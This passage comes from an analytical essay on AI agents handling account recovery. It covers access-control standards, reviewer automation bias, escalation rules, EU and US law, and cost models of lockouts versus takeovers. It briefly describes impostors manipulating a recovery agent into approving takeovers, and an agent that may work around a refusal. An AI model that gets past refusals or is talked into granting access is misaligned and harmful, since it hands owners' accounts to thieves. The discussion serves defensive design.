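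Most commenters in a separate NIST consultation on agent security thought that established security principles still applied but needed adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). NIST has also proposed versions of its standard security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in and sharing identity information, is working on more specific rules. Its 2025 white paper came from a group of outside experts and its own members studying identity in AI systems (OpenID Foundation, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*, 2025). In June 2026, the foundation approved two working drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers the authorization of tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. The other covers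 requests that a policy can't authorize yet because something is missing, such as an approval or the user's consent.

The draft on missing approvals could be especially useful for privileged actions. An agent that is refused without explanation may look for a way around the refusal. If the service sends a standard reply identifying the missing approval, the agent can seek that approval through legitimate means, and the service can check it when it arrives. Both documents are still drafts and may change before companies can rely on them.

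### Rules that are wrong, broken or missing

A fixed check enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. Sharma and Grossman say that AC4A relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly and can't verify the description. Such a description can easily be wrong. Their sample code for a calendar, for example, infers the type of action from the name of the call. Names containing words such as "create" or "add" count as creating, names containing "update", "edit" or "modify" count as writing, and everything else counts as reading. If the calendar had a call named `delete_event`, an agent with read-only permission could erase the user's appointments. Every check would pass, and the log would record the deletions as permitted reads.

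The sample is only an illustration, and a developer could correct it in one line. Being easy to correct is the main advantage of putting the rule in code. A developer can test every call in the list, and a corrected rule stays corrected however an attacker words the next request. But a mistake in the rule affects every account until somebody finds it. A second check in separately written code helps if it doesn't rely on the same assumptions.

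Some critics think no set of allow-or-deny rules will be enough. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, propose a separate reasoning system that would consider the relationship between the people involved, the setting and the purpose of a request. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask for a summary of a financial report. The manager gets the figures and client names, while the analyst gets an overview without them.

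Fixed rules can handle the example better than Li and colleagues suggest, because the company could prepare two summaries and let the employee's role determine which one the agent can open. Their proposal is also untested, and the request could fool a reasoning system that reads it. But they are right that a company can't prepare an answer for every situation, and that a rule covering most cases will sometimes refuse a reasonable request.

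A harder case in account recovery is the owner who has lost every proof that a program can check. If the company lets a person or an agent judge that owner's story, fixed checks can limit only the damage from a wrong decision. The company might allow 20 such recoveries a day, each after a week's notice to the account's old addresses. Impostors could then take at most 20 accounts a day this way, but the limit would not ensure that the recoveries went to real owners. Impostors could also use up the daily limit with false claims, leaving real owners to wait.

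## When a person should take over the decision

If an account owner has lost every proof that a program can check, somebody has to use judgment to let them back in, and most companies would give that job to an employee. Many also want a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. In both cases, the human decision may only add delay, although companies assume it adds security.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for three jobs: approving an agent's action beforehand, deciding a case that the rules can't settle, and helping someone an automated decision has harmed. A person well placed to do one job may be useless at another.

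### Approving an agent's action

Suppose an impostor tells a recovery agent that they own an account and have lost access to its registered email. The agent believes this and writes to a reviewer: "Owner has lost access to registered email and wants to use a new address. Recommend approval." Ownership was the only thing in doubt, but the agent presented it as fact, so the reviewer sees a routine case and approves it.

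Suppose the agent alone would believe one impostor in 100, and a reviewer working alone from the account's records would believe 20 in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one impostor in 500 would get past both. But a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can't tell a true claim from a false one, and might approve 95% of the impostors the agent believed. Nearly one impostor in 100 would get past both, almost as many as with no reviewer.

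To be useful, a reviewer needs information that the agent didn't write. A program can take it from account records: when the owner last logged in, how long the current address has been registered, and whether the new address appears in requests for other accounts. If someone used the account from the owner's usual phone an hour ago, the requester's claim to be locked out looks doubtful.

The reviewer also needs time to read this and the authority to refuse. A reviewer whose manager counts closed cases per hour may have that authority in theory but not in practice.

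It also helps a lot if the reviewer can reach the owner through a separate channel, such as a phone number that was on the account before the request arrived. The requester must not supply the number. At Co-op, a call to the employee's usual phone might have exposed the impostor. Employers can also ask a manager who knows the employee's face and voice. A free platform has nobody like that to ask and could rarely afford to call the owner.

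A reviewer who has none of these things contributes only a delay, which a program can impose more cheaply.

### Why good information may not be enough

Reviewers may follow automated advice instead of checking the information they get, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to mention, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments that were always correct.

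Both errors have equivalents in account recovery. A reviewer may never open a case that the agent didn't flag, or may approve a bad recommendation even though the evidence against it is on the same screen.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review centered on healthcare, estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. It also found that the software usually improved performance overall, because its advice was right more often than not. This overall benefit is less reassuring for identity decisions, where attackers look for the cases the agent gets wrong.

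Adding a second reviewer may not help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) found that two-person crews of professional pilots were as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone. Accountability seems to work better. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

None of this research involved an attacker, and most of it predates language models, which can also write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. Evidence from coding agents supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they weren't reviewing identity claims.

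One remedy is to have reviewers record a decision from the evidence before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for a small number of cases. A company can also plant known frauds in the queue to test whether reviewers are still examining the evidence.

### Cases the rules can't settle

No rule settles the case of Ruth, who lost her phone and mailbox and never saved a recovery code. Tomas Stamulis, chief security officer at the VPN company Surfshark, thinks people have an advantage here. He says in TechRound's *Hackers Tricked Instagram’s AI To Leak Your Log In Details* that a human "might eventually notice something isn't right", whereas an AI doesn't stop the conversation.

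Research on lie detection gives little support to the idea that a person can tell when a requester is lying. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which pooled results from more than 24,000 people, found that they judged 61% of true statements to be true, but also 53% of lies. If the odds that a requester is the real owner start at 19 to 1, and a reviewer with that accuracy believes the requester, the odds rise only to about 22 to 1. Trained staff may do better with practice, although the phone company employees in the Princeton study also had practice.

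A person can add more by looking for new evidence. Ruth might still have a bank card she once used to pay for the service, or be able to describe a support case from three years ago that never appeared on her public profile. An agent could ask for these from a list, but a person can also follow up on something nobody thought to list, and can be held responsible for the result.

Sometimes there will be no such evidence, and then the person should refuse. A company that treats every refusal as poor service is in effect telling staff to approve requests, even if it has given them discretion to refuse.

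### Triggers for escalation

Escalation works best when ordinary code decides which cases a person must see. If the agent makes that choice, an attacker who can persuade it to approve a request can probably also persuade it not to escalate that request. The agent can still add cases to the review queue, as long as it can't remove any.

| Trigger | What a program can detect | What the person should do |
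|---|---|---|
| Irreversible change | A request to delete the account, transfer its username or export its contents | Reach the owner through an older channel before anything happens |
| High-value account | Administrator rights, a public office, stored payments or a very short username | Ask for an additional proof and get a second approval |
| Conflicting evidence | A correct recovery code from a new device while the owner's usual phone is still active | Contact both parties and find out which one is the owner |
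| Recent change of contact details | A new email address or phone number in the past 30 days | Write to the previous address as well as the new one |
| Repeated attempts | Several failed requests for one account, or one new address in requests for many | Warn the owners and look for a wider attack |

Thirty days is only a plausible starting point, and a company would have to adjust it to the frauds it sees. Most requests should not trigger a human review. If Ruth has her printed code and her password, and nobody objects during the week's wait, a reviewer would have little to add.

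Rules that send a decision to a person can also limit the damage when another check fails. If Instagram had sent every username change to a person for a few days after a password reset, the thieves would still have gotten into the accounts, but they might not have been able to take the usernames.

Repeated recovery attempts should delay only the recovery request and leave the owner's normal login working, so that an attacker can't lock the owner out by making repeated requests.

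### Queues and attackers who want a person

Human review slows sharply as the number of incoming cases approaches the team's capacity. In the simplest queueing model, a team that can settle *c* cases a day and receives *a* takes an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) days to settle each one. If the team can settle 100 cases a day and receives 90, the average is 2.4 hours. At 99 it is a full day, and at 101 the backlog grows for as long as cases keep arriving at that rate. An attacker who adds nine false claims a day to the original 90 could therefore make real owners wait ten times as long. The backlog also puts pressure on staff to hurry, leaving them less time to review each case properly.

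Some attackers will want their case to reach a person. If staff can be persuaded to approve a request that a fixed check would reject, an impostor has good reason to fail the check and ask for help. Successful intrusions through help desks suggest that this would often work.

A company can reduce this risk by letting staff refuse any request, including one that has passed every automated check, but not letting them waive the notice to old addresses or the waiting period. If an impostor persuaded a support worker to approve a request, the owner would still have a week to object.

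Frustration is a poor reason to escalate a recovery claim, since Alibaba's workers put less effort into chats escalated for that reason. An impostor can also fake frustration, and an angry caller who says their business is losing money every hour gives a tired worker a strong reason to skip a step. Anger is a much better reason to offer help when somebody reports that a thief has already taken their account.

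### Owners who couldn't reach anyone

After the Instagram takeovers, many people needed help from a human. According to MacRumors (2026), some users who lost accounts over that weekend couldn't recover them through the AI and had no option to speak to a person. One user quoted by CPO Magazine said they spent six hours trying to reach human support, during which Meta's assistant gave them four broken links in a row.

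These are individual complaints, and nobody has published what share of victims had this experience. Even Jane Wong, who got back in within minutes, told Business Insider that she wished Meta had explained the incident earlier. Some of the failures may also have been a side effect of the repair, since Meta switched off its recovery tool that Sunday.

In March, Meta wrote that people would continue to play a key role in its riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It didn't mention owners whose accounts had been stolen.

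People who help owners recover stolen accounts need different powers from reviewers who approve actions. They need to be able to read the agent's logs, end the thief's sessions and restore the previous contact details. Owners also need a way to reach a person without going through the agent, because an agent that accepted the thief as the owner may treat the real owner as the impostor.

Impostors will also use this route by claiming to be victims. Staff can respond by freezing the account before deciding who owns it. A freeze stops a thief from reading or deleting more messages, and if the report is false, the owner loses only a day or two of access. To keep strangers from freezing accounts out of spite, the company could accept such reports only from an address or device that used to be linked to the account.

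### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

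Adding a token human reviewer doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it.

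It is much less clear when a lost account is significant enough. The Uber drivers lost their income, and a shop that sells through Instagram could make a similar case. Someone who lost a few holiday photos would have a weaker case, and someone who lost fifteen years of messages falls somewhere in between.

A false accept, in which an agent gives an account to an impostor, harms the account's owner rather than the person who made the request. Article 22 may be worded broadly enough to cover the owner, but courts have not settled this.

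The EU has been considering changes to Article 22 since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took a similar view. Its presidency said in an April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, that its compromise would preserve the prohibition.

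The next compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of May 21, kept the right to human intervention. It also clarified that companies could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A platform could then argue more easily that automated recovery is necessary for its contract with users, but it would still have to give owners who were refused a human review if they asked for one.

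None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions changes on AI training, biometric checks and cookies, but none to Article 22. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February. Negotiations between the two can begin only after that.

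### Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to run a complaints system. Under paragraph 6, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A model can still help prepare the decision.

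The rule is stricter than Article 22 in that it has no exception for contracts or consent, but it covers fewer decisions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets users complain when a platform removes their content or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. They can also complain about how the platform handled a notice of illegal content. The rule therefore doesn't cover a refusal to reset a password.

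| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | DSA Article 20(6) |
|---|---|---|
| A platform disables an account because of what a hijacker posted | Probably applies if software alone decided and the loss is serious | Applies once the owner complains |
| A recovery agent refuses the real owner | May apply, depending on how much the account matters | Probably doesn't apply |
| A recovery agent lets in an impostor | Unsettled | Probably doesn't apply, unless the owner reports illegal content and the platform rejects the report |
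| An employer's agent refuses access to an internal system | Applies only if the effect is serious, such as losing the ability to work | Doesn't apply, because the system isn't an online platform |

The first two rows can describe the same owner. Someone whose account was hijacked has a right to a complaint decision supervised by staff if Meta disabled the account after the hijacker's posts, but may not have that right if the hijacker only locked them out.

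Article 12 of the DSA may also help the second owner, because it requires online services to let users choose a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Under the accompanying explanation, included in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, services should also assign enough people to answer in good time. A locked-out user in the EU can use this to argue for contact with a person, but it doesn't specify what that person must be able to do for them.

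The two laws can also apply together, because handling a complaint usually means processing personal data. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, has issued guidelines on how the laws interact.

Enforcement is also uncertain. A 2026 European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asked the Commission how it checks that platforms don't leave complaints to software. It cited a report that proceedings often went more than 90 or 180 days without a decision, and a shop owner who has to wait six months gets little benefit from a right to a human decision.

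### A trial that could settle the question

Nobody has published a direct comparison of people and agents on account recovery, but a company could run one with the same volunteers and paid testers it would use to measure its error rates. Some of the volunteers would deliberately set aside every normal proof. The company would then put the same cases through several kinds of review:

- staff alone, working from the account's records
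- the agent alone
- staff who see the agent's summary and recommendation
- staff who see the records and decide before the agent's recommendation appears

For each group, the test would report how many impostors got in, how many owners were turned away, how long they waited and what each case cost. All groups need the same cases; otherwise one might look better only because it had easier impostors. Some testers should also make repeated attempts and share what works, as the Instagram attackers did.

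The trial need not be enormous. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a false-accept rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 fraudulent cases for each kind of review, and distinguishing 5% from 3% takes about 1,500. Keeping the work realistic is harder. Reviewers who know that half their cases are fraudulent will be more suspicious than staff who see one fraud a week, so the company would have to mix the test cases into an ordinary queue.

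Human approval is worth paying for if staff who decide before seeing the agent's recommendation stop many impostors the agent would have let in. If staff who see the recommendation first let in nearly as many impostors as the agent alone, the company would do better to drop those approvals and have the staff help owners who have already lost their accounts.

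## Weighing wrongful lockouts against account takeovers

Even a good trial might not settle whether a company should delegate account recovery to an AI agent. If the agent lets in more real owners than staff do, but also more impostors, the company has to decide how many lockouts are as bad as one takeover. The comparison comes down to a sum:

total harm = (false rejects × harm of a lockout) + (false accepts × harm of a takeover)

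A hypothetical service gets 1,000,000 recovery requests a month, 1% of them fraudulent. Its staff wrongly refuse 30% of owners and admit 5% of impostors. An agent also admits 5% of impostors but wrongly refuses only 10% of owners, so it is clearly better.

Then somebody finds a way to make the agent approve almost any request, and the method spreads. Fraudulent requests rise to 50,000 a month, and 90% of them succeed.

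| Invented example, one month | Owners wrongly refused | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 297,000 | 500 |
| Agent, normally | 99,000 | 500 |
| Agent, during the bypass | 99,000 | 45,000 |

The agent still prevents 198,000 lockouts, but it now causes 44,500 more takeovers than staff would. It does more harm than staff if a takeover is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a lockout (198,000 / 44,500).

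### How bad is each mistake?

A takeover usually includes a lockout, because the thief changes the password and contact details. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Meta, Sara Isgur alleges that hackers took over her Facebook account in June 2023. She lost years of photos and messages, and says the hackers used the account to try to scam her friends and family. A takeover can therefore also harm people who never dealt with the recovery system.

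A takeover also leads to another recovery request, which is difficult to resolve because the account now lists the thief's contact details. In the hypothetical bypass, up to 45,000 owners would face this problem.

The relative harm of a wrongful lockout and an account takeover varies among users. A shop loses sales every day it is locked out, while a journalist might accept losing an account permanently to keep a thief from reading messages from sources. Letting users choose stricter recovery, as OpenAI does, works better than weighing the two harms the same way for everyone.

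### Owners who try again

The refusal rates in the example are per request, but owners often try more than once. If staff make independent mistakes, an owner who asks three times has only a 2.7% chance of three refusals. An agent might refuse the same owner for the same reason every time.

If all 990,000 honest requests came from different owners, and each owner tried up to three times, staff would leave about 27,000 locked out and the agent could leave 99,000, which would reverse the comparison. Impostors can try again too, and three attempts would raise their chance of getting past staff from 5% to 14%. These staff figures assume independent mistakes, which isn't fully true because real staff share the same rules. A company should still count both refusals and owners who never get back in.

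### Detection time

The bypass multiplies the agent's false accepts by 90 because every conversation has the same flaw. The damage over a year depends heavily on how quickly the company finds the bypass. Assuming no retries and twelve 30-day months, the agent prevents 2,376,000 lockouts a year. The table shows the effect of one bypass a year.

| Length of the bypass | Extra takeovers | The agent is worse if a takeover is this many times as bad as a lockout |
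|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 1,500 | 1,600 |
| 7 days | about 10,400 | 229 |
| 45 days | 66,750 | 36 |
| All year | 534,000 | 4.4 |

These figures are based on a constant number of takeovers per day. If the daily number doubles every five days as the method spreads, about half of all takeovers happen in the last five days before the flaw is found, so finding it five days sooner roughly halves the total.

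A large wave of takeovers also makes each one worse. A support team that can help 500 victims a month can't help 45,000, so thieves keep the accounts for longer.

### Caps, delays and reversibility

A rate limit reduces takeovers but can also turn away owners. Suppose 2% of the owners the agent normally helps, about 600 a day, recover through a new email address, and the bypass works only on that route. Without a cap, the bypass admits 1,500 impostors a day. Capping these recoveries at 1,000 a day, in order of arrival, would stop about 790 takeovers and turn away about 310 owners. That is worthwhile if a takeover is more than 0.4 times as bad as a lockout, which is nearly always true. Since ordinary demand would rarely reach the cap, reaching it would also be a sign to the company that something was wrong.

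A waiting period is harder to justify if it applies to everyone. Suppose 70% of owners notice a warning and object within a week, and a week's wait does 5% as much harm as a lockout. Making all 891,000 owners who recover their accounts each month wait would do as much harm as 44,550 lockouts. It would prevent 350 takeovers in a normal month, so a takeover would have to be about 127 times as bad as a lockout to justify the wait.

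If only the owners who want a new address have to wait, the harm to owners falls to the equivalent of 891 lockouts. If every impostor also needs a new address, the delay would still prevent 350 takeovers, and the required ratio would fall to about 2.5.

Reversing a takeover limits the harm that grows the longer the thief has the account, but it doesn't reduce the other harm or the number of takeovers. Wrongful lockouts can be reversed too, and an owner who gets in a day late usually loses much less than one who never does.

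### The 45 days on Instagram

The Instagram takeovers averaged about 450 accounts a day at the upper bound, less than a third of the rate in the invented bypass.

If a takeover was ten times as bad as a lockout, Meta's tool would have made up for the takeovers only by restoring access to about 202,000 owners, or 4,500 a day, whom Meta's other procedures would have refused. Meta has not published how many owners regained access through the tool.

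Even if the tool did more good by resolving wrongful lockouts than harm by allowing takeovers, that wouldn't excuse the flaw. Meta could have had most of the benefit with the email check working, because owners who could still read their registered mailbox didn't need the tool to accept any other address.

The takeovers may also have surged late, which the daily average would not show. If most of the takeovers came after instructions spread on Telegram, Meta could have prevented most of them by finding the flaw only a few days earlier.

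### A single access grant inside a company

Inside a company, a single false accept for an administrator role may expose everything, so the number to estimate is the chance that at least one occurs.

Suppose an organization receives 20 fraudulent requests a year for administrator access. If each has an independent 5% chance of being approved by staff, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose instead that an AI agent handles the requests, and that it has a 5% chance of having a flaw that admits all 20 but otherwise admits none. On average, one request succeeds in either case, but the chance of any succeeding is only 5% with the agent. That advantage disappears if attackers can find the flaw beforehand by testing the same commercial product.

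Breaches can be so expensive that even a small increase in their likelihood can still outweigh the savings from fewer lockouts. Suppose an agent prevents 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, each of which would have cost $200 in lost work, so it saves $400,000 a year. If a breach would cost $50 million, the agent stops being worthwhile once it raises the yearly chance of a breach by 0.8 percentage points. At the $380 million that Clorox says its breach cost, the limit is about 0.1 points. No ordinary test could measure such a small difference.

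Quick detection and caps on the number of grants help less here. The intruders at Co-op began misusing the stolen account about an hour after the reset, and a cap of one grant a day still allows the one grant an attacker needs. A company can do more by limiting what each grant gives access to.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company chooses how much to delegate to an AI agent, but its users may suffer most of the harm. Whether they can get compensation from the company depends partly on whether it is responsible for what the agent does.

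*Moffatt v. Air Canada* addressed this for a chatbot's statements. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the same answer ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers didn't have to check one against the other. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

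Sookman (2024) described the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, it isn't a court decision. But its reasoning would make it hard for a company to blame its AI agent. By the same reasoning, Meta's distinction between the agent and the "back-end checks" wouldn't affect who is responsible, because both belonged to Meta.

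The victim of a takeover would probably need a different legal claim. Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to have relied on a misleading statement. In the Instagram takeovers, the impostors talked to the assistant, and the owners did not rely on anything it said. An owner would have to show, for example, that the company broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care of the account.

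Air Canada also lost its contractual defence because it never gave the tribunal the relevant terms. A platform that submits its terms might do better.

### Facebook's terms and *Isgur v. Meta*

Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* quotes Facebook's terms, which cap Meta's total liability to each user at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid Meta in the past year. If the same cap applied to Instagram, and no victim had paid Meta more than $100 in that year, Meta would owe at most about $2 million for all 20,225 accounts.

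Isgur's case is the class action that Judge Orrick dismissed in January 2026, though he allowed the users to amend it. According to Daily Journal's *Meta can't rely on terms of service to bar hacked account lawsuit* (2026), he still ruled that Meta's terms of service couldn't shield it from liability for its own alleged conduct. MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026) quotes him as saying that the terms didn't "definitively preclude" any of the claims, but that the users had to be more specific.

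The users filed a third amended complaint, and Meta asked Orrick to dismiss that too, arguing that its terms don't guarantee access to an account (MLex, *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action*, 2026). In July, Xu Yuan reported that the judge had indicated the claims would probably proceed (*Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*, 2026). That would let the users try to prove their case, but it wouldn't mean that Meta had done anything wrong.

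Isgur sued Meta in September 2024, well before the Instagram takeovers, for allegedly failing to return hacked accounts. A win for Isgur could make lockouts more expensive for Meta, but it wouldn't necessarily decide who pays when a company's own AI agent gives an account to a thief. Courts don't appear to have answered that question yet.

### The SIM-change rules

The US Federal Communications Commission considered a similar trade-off for phone numbers when it adopted rules on SIM changes in November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It wanted to stop impostors without obstructing customers, because most requests are legitimate and someone without a working phone may be unable to call for help.

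The rules require carriers to use secure authentication and bar them from accepting recent payments or call records as proof of identity, which the Princeton callers had easily exploited. Carriers must also notify customers before making a SIM change, offer a free lock against such changes, and investigate fraud at no cost to the victim. The FCC decided against a mandatory 24-hour delay, for much the same reason that making everyone wait did badly in the invented example.

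Carriers must also keep records of how many requests they receive, how many succeed or fail, how many successful ones are fraudulent, and how long they take on average to fix a fraudulent change. These records supply most of the inputs to the harm formula. The main missing input is the number of false rejects, because the count of failed requests includes both impostors and honest customers. Carriers have to give these records to the FCC only on request, so customers can't use them to compare carriers.

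The authentication requirement applies to a carrier whether a person or an AI agent handles the request. Another rule stops "employees" who deal with customers from seeing account information before authentication. A carrier might argue that "employees" doesn't include AI agents, although an agent could leak the same hints as an employee.

Two consumer groups, the National Consumer Law Center and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wanted carriers to cover victims' losses in full so that carriers would have a strong financial reason to prevent fraud. The FCC refused. It agreed with the wireless industry that carriers are "but one link in the chain", and said that making them pay would weaken the incentive for banks, email providers and others to rely less on phone numbers. Victims can still sue, and following the rules doesn't protect a carrier from liability. In later comments, EPIC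 (2024) asked the FCC to close loopholes that let carriers escape liability in court.

The FCC's argument is reasonable for phone companies, because thieves often do the most damage with a stolen number by using it to log in to accounts at other companies. It is much weaker for a platform whose agent resets the platform's own accounts. In the Instagram case, Meta ran both the recovery tool and the service whose accounts the thieves entered.

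In July 2024, the FCC postponed compliance with all of its SIM-swapping and port-out fraud rules until the White House budget office approved them. According to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), the FCC expected approval no earlier than late November that year.

### Why a company may delegate too much

A company can profit from an agent that does more harm than good if it keeps the savings from automation while its users suffer the account takeovers. If the company discovers the bypass in the earlier hypothetical example, it can switch the agent off for a month and send requests to staff, or leave the agent on while engineers look for the fault.

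The agent saves $3 per request in support costs. A lockout does $50 of harm, including $5 in advertising revenue that the company loses. A takeover does $500 of harm, including $20 that the company pays for notices and repairs.

| Effect of leaving the agent on for the month | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper support | +$3.0 million | +$3.0 million |
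| 198,000 fewer lockouts | +$1.0 million | +$9.9 million |
| 44,500 more takeovers | −$0.9 million | −$22.3 million |
| Total | +$3.1 million | −$9.4 million |

The company does best by leaving the agent on, even though this causes a large overall loss. For the same reason, it may spend too little on monitoring that would catch the next bypass sooner.

Bad publicity adds to the company's costs, as the fall in Meta's share price suggests. But publicity gives it little reason to look for a flaw that nobody outside the company has noticed.

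In the example, the company would switch the agent off if each takeover cost it more than about $90, so an automatic payment of $100 to every victim would be enough to make it do so. But few people will sue for $100, and if only one victim in 20 collected it, compensation would cost the company an average of $5 per takeover.

Making companies pay only for takeovers would encourage wrongful lockouts, because a company could avoid the payments by refusing nearly every recovery request. Companies can also neglect locked-out owners without using an AI agent. Isgur alleges that Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and early 2023, with the second round concentrated in customer service and support, and that it expected its 2023 operating expenses to fall by about $3 billion. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show what Meta saved on support. A platform would have better incentives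 if it also had to pay for lockouts, for example through a penalty for leaving owners without an answer for weeks.

Employers already bear more of both costs. They pay locked-out employees for hours they can't work, and they pay for much of the damage when an intruder gets in, although customers whose data the intruder copies bear some of it.
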